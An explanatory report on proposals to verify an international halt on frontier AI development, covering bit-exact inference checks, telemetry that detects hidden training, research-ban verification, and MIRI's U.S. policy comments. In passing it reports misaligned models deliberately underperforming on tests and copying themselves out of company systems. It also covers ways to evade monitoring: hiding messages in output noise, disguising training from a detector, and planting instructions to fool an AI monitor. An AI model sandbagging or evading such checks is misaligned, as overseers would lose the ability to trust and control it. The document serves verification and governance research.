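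Sampling works only if the taps record everything, so the system would need cheap, mass-produced shielding to stop data leaving by radio or through power lines. Such shielding does not exist yet. Monitoring declared training would be harder than monitoring inference, because the sealed group might have to include a whole training cluster, or the taps would have to handle much faster internal connections. A failed check could result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. The governments would have to agree beforehand on how to identify the cause, or repeated false alarms could destroy the agreement.

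Cankaya presents the system as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. Some parts are ordinary commercial products. For example, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. But nobody has built the complete system or tested it against a hostile state. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which describes the taps in more detail, also doesn't address undeclared chips.

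### Can a second computer get exactly the same answer?

The system requires the repeated computation to match the original, but AI chips round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total. Many engineers therefore regard small differences between runs as unavoidable. An owner could use these differences to hide messages in a model's output, or blame them when a check failed.

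Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this noise is predictable. Cankaya rented several types of NVIDIA chip and ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families on unmodified, widely used software. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when they used the same hardware, software, model, division of work among chips and number of requests processed together. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

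Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters. The program reproduced every value from the A100, L40, L40S and H100 chips for one of the two main kinds of layer. It also matched all 71 million values in a test of the other kind, the attention layer. Inspectors would therefore not need the same hardware as the owner, and a mismatch would be evidence that the owner had misreported something.

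This would also take little computing power. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 requests a day to a model with 100 billion active parameters would take the raw power of about three high-end processors. Imitating the rounding would multiply that by at least ten.

The study covers only inference on NVIDIA chips. Most frontier models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model handles each word. These models gave repeatable results in nearly all of Cankaya's tests, but the program cannot imitate them yet. Training involves further steps in which the order of addition may vary. The method can show that a chip did the inference its owner claims. To rule out training, inspectors would also have to show that the claimed work accounts for the chip's time and memory. Ways of doing this are still at an early stage.

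### Recognising training from power and temperature

A less demanding method ignores the content of the work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings once a second. NVIDIA chips already provide these readings, which include power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. During training, a model processes each piece of text and then works backwards to calculate how its parameters should change. The backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. An owner can spread this energy use over time but can reduce it only by training less.

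Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centers. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. A program trained on readings from these runs told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

They then spent five rounds trying to disguise training and improving the program in response. The program learned to catch every disguise it had seen. When they tested it on each of the 20 families of disguise without having shown it that family, its accuracy averaged about 92%, and was at least 99.6% when the training used several chips together. It did worst when the evader had studied the inner workings of an earlier version, catching between 43% and 87% of those disguises when it had not seen them before.

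The result for several chips is the most encouraging, since a dangerous training run would need many. But the tests used at most eight chips at once and the runs averaged under three minutes, so nobody knows how well the program would do with thousands of chips over several weeks. The program also gave false alarms about 3% of the time, which would wrongly flag about 300 chips at any moment in a data center with 10,000 chips doing only inference. The method may be most useful for choosing which records to re-run.

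The owner could also falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that a treaty would require tamper-resistant readings, an authenticated channel to carry them and protected monitoring software. Developers still have to build these. The method is closer to ready for cloud companies that want to know what their customers are doing, because the customers do not control the machines.

### How much could governments use now?

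The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount and location of computing power among the things governments could verify already or soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a longer report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements. It estimates that governments would need a few years of serious effort before they could verify detailed rules on what happens in data centers. They would have to install specialized verification hardware and build a data center, checked by both sides, that could process private data without exposing it.

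Cankaya's taps and isolated computers would do much the same jobs, but they are meant to be a system that governments could install in weeks or months. The 2026 studies only partly support that goal. They showed that computations can be re-run exactly and training recognized on real chips, but the secure system around these methods is still a design. A Halt that began tomorrow would have to rely on inspectors, slow cables and switched-off machines. Switching off every chip that inspectors cannot check would deprive the public of much of the everyday AI use that the team hopes to preserve.

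### What if a member cheats in secret?

All these methods assume that inspectors know where the chips are. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a discussion of Cankaya's system on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the system would fail if a government could build secret data centers. Cankaya agreed, and replied that this was a separate and mostly political problem.

Scher and colleagues rely on informants, intelligence services and surprise inspections to detect violations. Their draft agreement would cancel any contract that forbids an employee to report a violation, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's order. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. Each country would face at most 20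 such inspections a year.

A large secret project would need researchers, builders, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Scher and colleagues also expect whistleblowers to be more willing to come forward if the world is worried enough about AI to have signed such a treaty. That is plausible, but it is hard to know how many people would take the risk in a country that punishes dissent severely. A bigger weakness is that the United States and China could each veto an inspection at home, though a veto would look suspicious.

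Better methods for distributed training, which spreads one training run over many separate sites, make the problem worse. The team's study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), concludes that a determined developer could use distributed training to get around every existing or proposed limit on computation. The extra cost makes this unattractive today, but the loophole is growing as the methods improve. Technical countermeasures are not enough by themselves. The study recommends tracking chips by their memory as well as their speed, and combining chip registries with whistleblower programs, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work. It concludes that together these measures would make such projects possible to monitor again.

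Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, are similarly hopeful about detecting customers who split a training run among several cloud companies. Their method requires each company to recognise training on its own machines, which Rahman and Tajdari's program is meant to do. The method would not help with a government that hides its own chips. Verification would then depend more on watching people than on counting machines, so its effectiveness is harder to predict.

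### Checking the ban on research

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could check the draft's ban on research, even without large buildings to look for, because there are so few experts. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, based partly on the contributor lists of six major models, which total 2,708 names. The people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

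Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain what is illegal and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do work that is now forbidden, with their home government observing, and keep track of where those people work. Both countries could also place auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI companies. Keeping track of jobs has a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. AI researchers who lost their jobs under a Halt might need something similar.

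The team returned to the question in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which lists 28 possible methods. These include search warrants, whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and reviews of the code that companies use for training. Code reviews could be especially useful because developers would already have to show inspectors their code for medium-sized training runs. An unfamiliar method in that code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. The team acknowledges that some methods are not ready and that others may prove undesirable. For example, regular interviews by foreign officials would be a serious imposition on people who had done nothing wrong.

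How well these checks work depends on how much computation the experiments need, how rare the experts are and how much of the research AI systems can do themselves. Computation is already a problem, since Barnett's study of past innovations found that many needed little of it. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an alternative approach to AI without attracting attention. Such a group might well fail, but inspectors would be unlikely to find it.

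Automation threatens the method more directly. Inspectors learn little from interviews and employment records if a few people can direct AI systems that do the work of hundreds. They would then have to monitor what people ask existing models to do, which is much harder than detecting training. Cankaya's system could in principle do this by having an AI model read the sampled records and flag forbidden research. Nobody yet knows how accurate the model would be, and the people being inspected could try to manipulate it by hiding instructions in the records.

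## The team's advice to governments and how it was received

The team has directed most of its advice at the United States. Between March 2024 and May 2025 it sent eight formal comments to federal agencies and senators, all listed on MIRI's research page, and in November 2025 it published a post on a Senate bill. Nearly all of its requests fell far short of a Halt. The agencies had mostly asked narrow questions about testing, reporting or purchasing, and they could not have ordered a moratorium. Seven of the eight comments also came before the agenda in which the team set out its full case for an Off Switch.

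### The first comments

The team's first comment went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had asked whether the government should restrict open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The team urged the agency to set a good precedent for more capable systems. In July 2024 the agency recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict releases yet.

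In April 2024 MIRI (2024) advised the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal purchasing. The team thought agencies should not buy a powerful AI system (one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP) unless someone could explain how it might cause large-scale harm and why the tests for those harms were adequate. The team added that this might be impossible with current methods, so the advice could have kept the most advanced models out of government, including the intelligence agencies. The team also wanted similar restrictions on private companies.

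The next month the team wrote to four senators, led by Mitt Romney, who had published a framework for preventing extreme misuse of AI. MIRI (2024) called the framework an excellent first step and asked the senators to extend it to harm that no user intends, such as a model copying itself to a less secure computer. Because this could happen before release, the team wanted developers to test models during training too. It also asked for outside audits and a regulator that could lower the framework's compute threshold. In June the team asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to add misalignment to its list of risks from generative AI (MIRI, *Comments on NIST AI RMF*, 2024). NIST's final list, published that July, had twelve categories and did not include misalignment.

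### What tests of a model can show

The team's next comment to NIST, in September 2024, was about AI 800-1, a draft guide to preventing the misuse of powerful models. MIRI (2024) supported the guide's aims but thought much of its advice relied on tests too uncertain to act on. The team asked for less optimistic language and several additions:

- independent experts should review, and ideally set or approve, each developer's limits on acceptable risk
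- limits should be numerical, for example at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that releasing a model kills more than 1,000 people
- developers should commit to halting development or limiting release if a model passes specified tests of dangerous ability
- developers should have a plan for withdrawing a model that turns out to be too dangerous

The second request does not fit well with the rest, because the team conceded that nobody had a good way to tell whether a model exceeded such a limit. For the most severe risks, the team therefore wanted a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, which independent assessors would check.

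*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains the reasoning behind these comments. When a model completes a dangerous task, testers know it can do at least that much, but they learn much less when it fails, because better instructions, better tools or further training might have made it succeed. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

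For misuse, testers can partly make up for this by being better than the attackers. They might use a version of the model without safety training, or train it specifically for dangerous tasks. They lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it. Misalignment is harder to test for, because a misaligned system might use abilities that no human has drawn out, or might deliberately do badly on the test. Developers can train a model to reveal a skill if they have examples of it, but they have none for attacks that nobody has thought of.

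Tests are also a poor guide to what the next model will be able to do. Under their safety policies, companies test for weaker "precursor" abilities that are supposed to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the two could appear together, or that the dangerous ability could arrive before the next round of tests.

The argument is strongest for misaligned systems. For misuse, it is still decent evidence of safety if skilled testers spend months trying to misuse a model and fail, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle be good enough. The problem also affects the draft treaty's checks on models during training. It was still unsolved in June 2026, when the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a national security think tank, found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI law depended on methods that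 did not yet exist. These requirements included tests for severe risks and outside audits.

NIST's AI Safety Institute issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) in January 2025 and asked for comments again. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the draft's broader guidance and welcomed several changes in line with the center's earlier feedback. Many groups commented, so it is hard to credit any one of them with a change. The guidance was also voluntary, so it would not have bound anyone even if it had included everything the team wanted.

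### A reporting rule close to an Off Switch

The comment most closely related to the team's main project was sent to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the bureau proposed that companies report quarterly on their largest training runs and computing clusters. MIRI (2024) wrote that this information could be crucial for "being able to prevent or halt dangerous AI development".

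The team supported quarterly reports but wanted companies to report unplanned large runs promptly, perhaps within a week. It expected algorithmic progress to force the bureau to lower the compute threshold over time. It also wanted much more detail about each cluster: the number and type of chips, their connections and power use, the split between training and inference, and the buyers of any chips sold. It wanted companies to explain who could order a shutdown and whether they had practised one. The team mentioned a fire at a French data center where cutting the power took three hours.

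A government with this information would have much of what it needs to begin a Halt, but the rule would not have limited anyone's training. Its threshold of 10^26 FLOP was also a hundred times the draft treaty's Strict Threshold.

Industry wanted less reporting, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that the bureau had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. The proposed rule carried out an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final version of the rule.

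### The AI Action Plan and chip exports

In early 2025 the new administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. It received more than 10,000 comments, according to a White House figure cited by the House Science Committee (2026). MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* said that AI could cause human extinction, but recommended steps that the team thought worthwhile even for people who disagreed. These included more government expertise, export controls, research on verification, coordination with China and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. The team also supported keeping America's technological lead.

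Other groups were blunter. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control and a mandatory off-switch on all advanced AI. MIRI wanted at least as much in the long run, but it asked for measures the administration might adopt.

The plan, released in July 2025, matched the team's requests fairly well on government expertise and exports. According to Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, it called for investment in understanding and controlling AI, kept a federal center for testing models, and endorsed export controls, with location checks on chips to help enforce them. This is weak evidence of the team's influence, though, because the Center for AI Safety had also asked for export controls and location checks.

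The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* went against the team's advice on China. It treated the country as a rival and called for American officials to study its models and counter its influence in international bodies. It also encouraged open-weight models, which are the hardest kind to contain.

The last formal comment, in May 2025, was about the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued it in its final days to limit how many advanced chips most countries could buy and to control exports of the most powerful closed models. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) supported the approach and suggested changes to the chip allocations and to the definition of a controlled model. It also discussed a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development, which brought it closer than any of the other comments to asking for a Halt. But the Commerce Department had announced the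 day before that it would rescind the rule. The team had written its comments to apply to export controls in general, so they could still be useful for a replacement.

### A Senate bill and the Constitution

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing (Reason, 2025). According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, developers that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The options would include licensing and even nationalization.

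MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives one author's views, is enthusiastic about the bill. The author liked its attention to loss of control and thought that domestic regulation would make the United States more credible in international talks. But the bill did nothing about AI development abroad and would not require companies to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The author acknowledged that the bill would not prevent ASI by itself. The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter lists no later action.

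A stronger law would also have to survive legal challenges. The team's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines the risk of lawsuits under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law if the government required licences for AI models or classified AI research. The First Amendment issue is whether a model, or what it writes, counts as speech. The team expects a court to rule that it does, though the court might not.

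Even then, the government could win. Courts have upheld restrictions on software that gave trading advice and on software that helped people make untraceable "ghost guns". The court in the trading case, *Vartuli*, declined to treat the software as protected speech, and the court in the gun case, *Rigby*, did not decide whether it was. The important factor in both cases was the government's interest in what the software did. The paper concludes that courts will accept content-neutral software rules, but it advises lawmakers to assume that software is strongly protected rather than risk learning this during a lawsuit.

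By this reasoning, a limit on chips or FLOP should be fairly easy to defend, because it applies regardless of the ideas a model expresses. The draft treaty's ban on publishing and teaching certain research would be much harder, since American courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop people from publishing.

### Officials and security specialists

Some officials have heard the team's views. Scher was one of fifteen experts at the roundtable that informed the UN's brief on verification. The brief supports monitoring chips, as the team does, and suggests that developers notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model. But it does not propose a halt, and it reports wide disagreement among experts about building verification into chips. The most optimistic thought this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic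 thought it was impossible.

Congress has moved toward oversight. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that in July 2026 six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, based on part of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the longer draft would require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and set up outside audits. The team, like many others, had asked Romney's group for audits two years earlier. The draft would also promote cooperation with allied governments on AI research, whereas the team wants an agreement with China to restrict that research.

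Security specialists who favour deterrence, such as Hendrycks, prefer threats to a treaty. Scher anticipated some of the objections based on arms control in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). Governments own the world's nuclear weapons, but private companies build AI, and not everyone sees AI as dangerous yet. The industry is also much bigger than the one that made CFCs, the chemicals that countries phased out to protect the ozone layer. Scher answered that a misaligned ASI would destroy its owner too, which gives each country a selfish reason to stop. This argument persuades only leaders who already accept that ASI would probably be misaligned.

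### Researchers and industry

People who work on AI policy have sometimes received the team's studies more warmly than its goal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the team's inventory of ways to halt AI in his newsletter, Import AI. He noted that people hold a range of views about stopping AI, but found the exercise very helpful. In July 2026 the draft agreement appeared in the proceedings of an academic conference on AI safety. In the abstract, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

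Much of the industry opposes even the limits on open models that the team has supported since its first comment. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter that 235 companies signed, including NVIDIA, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signers argued that closed models are not inherently safe either, because people can breach or misuse them. That is true, and the team has often warned about theft. But a company can improve its security or withdraw a closed model, while it can't take back an open model once people have downloaded it. The team had also told Romney's group that anyone with a model's parameters can quickly and cheaply remove its safety training.

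Employees of the leading companies were more sympathetic, and more than 1,300 of them signed a letter the same month asking for the ability to "pace" the frontier. The Institute for Progress discusses the letter alongside its own proposals for verification. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi drew a distinction much like the team's between an Off Switch and a Halt. Zvi wanted to prepare the means to slow down but, before a recent hack of the AI company Hugging Face, would have thought it premature to force companies to use them.

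Some safety researchers think a pause would do harm. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that alignment research went badly before 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study and MIRI was among the leaders of the field. MIRI agrees that its own research largely failed, but concludes that the problem is hard and needs more time. The comparison with the years before 2020 is also imperfect, because researchers would still have today's models during a Halt and could learn a great deal from them.

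Others want a "controlled takeoff", in which governments supervise and slow AI development but let it continue. They fear that a Halt lasting decades would collapse, and say such regimes often broke down in their war games. They would use somewhat more capable AIs, under strict control, to speed up safety research. Supporters of a Halt reply that an international body could approve particular experiments when researchers needed them, and that both plans begin with nearly the same controls on chips. If so, the two camps could work together for years before having to settle whether anyone can safely control an AI capable enough to help with safety research.

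### Would a disaster change minds?

The team's research agenda had suggested that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, might create the political will for a Halt. In August 2026 the team published a much more doubtful analysis, *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*. For an event to lead to effective action, it would have to:

- be likely to happen
- happen early enough for governments to respond
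- make a strong impression
- be sudden, so that people don't gradually get used to it
- surprise people enough to change their beliefs
- be something that the public blames on AI
- turn people against further AI development
- happen when a suitable policy is ready

The analysis applies the first seven criteria to several kinds of event. A pandemic started with AI's help would certainly get attention, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Governments might also respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. COVID-19 killed at least 15 million people, yet countries have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic.

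Military uses of AI are the least likely to provoke a backlash. An army that sees AI speed up its targeting will want more of it, and so will its rivals. Armed robots could frighten the public, but armies have introduced them gradually. When Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026, it drew little public reaction, and people may prefer losing machines to losing soldiers.

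A cyberattack on power or water supplies is more promising as a warning shot, since AI would almost certainly play a part and investigators could often detect its role. The 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage but caused fuel shortages and panic buying across the southeastern United States. But people expect such attacks, and companies can answer that defenders need AI too. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that people may draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weaker AI. After a terrorist attack, for instance, AI companies might say that the real danger was bad people and ask to build better defences faster.

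The team concludes that an effective warning shot may never come, so governments should act now. The individual cases are convincing, but the choice of cases makes the conclusion look stronger than it is. All the cases involve people using AI as a tool. The team leaves for later the events that would point most directly to loss of control, such as a developer catching a model copying itself out of the company's systems, or an AI operating independently of any human. It also leaves out mass unemployment, which would be hard to blame on anything but AI.

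### Positions in late 2026

By November 2026 governments and companies were talking more seriously about limits on AI, even though no single disaster of this kind had occurred. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. That timetable is ambitious, but such a framework could still allow companies to keep building more capable systems. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. Any Halt would need both the United States and China, but according to The Next Web neither signed the call, which also sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

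OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The team would stop well before the first limit and leave the decision to governments. OpenAI suggests measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Barnett and Thiergart had raised a similar problem two years earlier, that a low score does not prove a model is weak.
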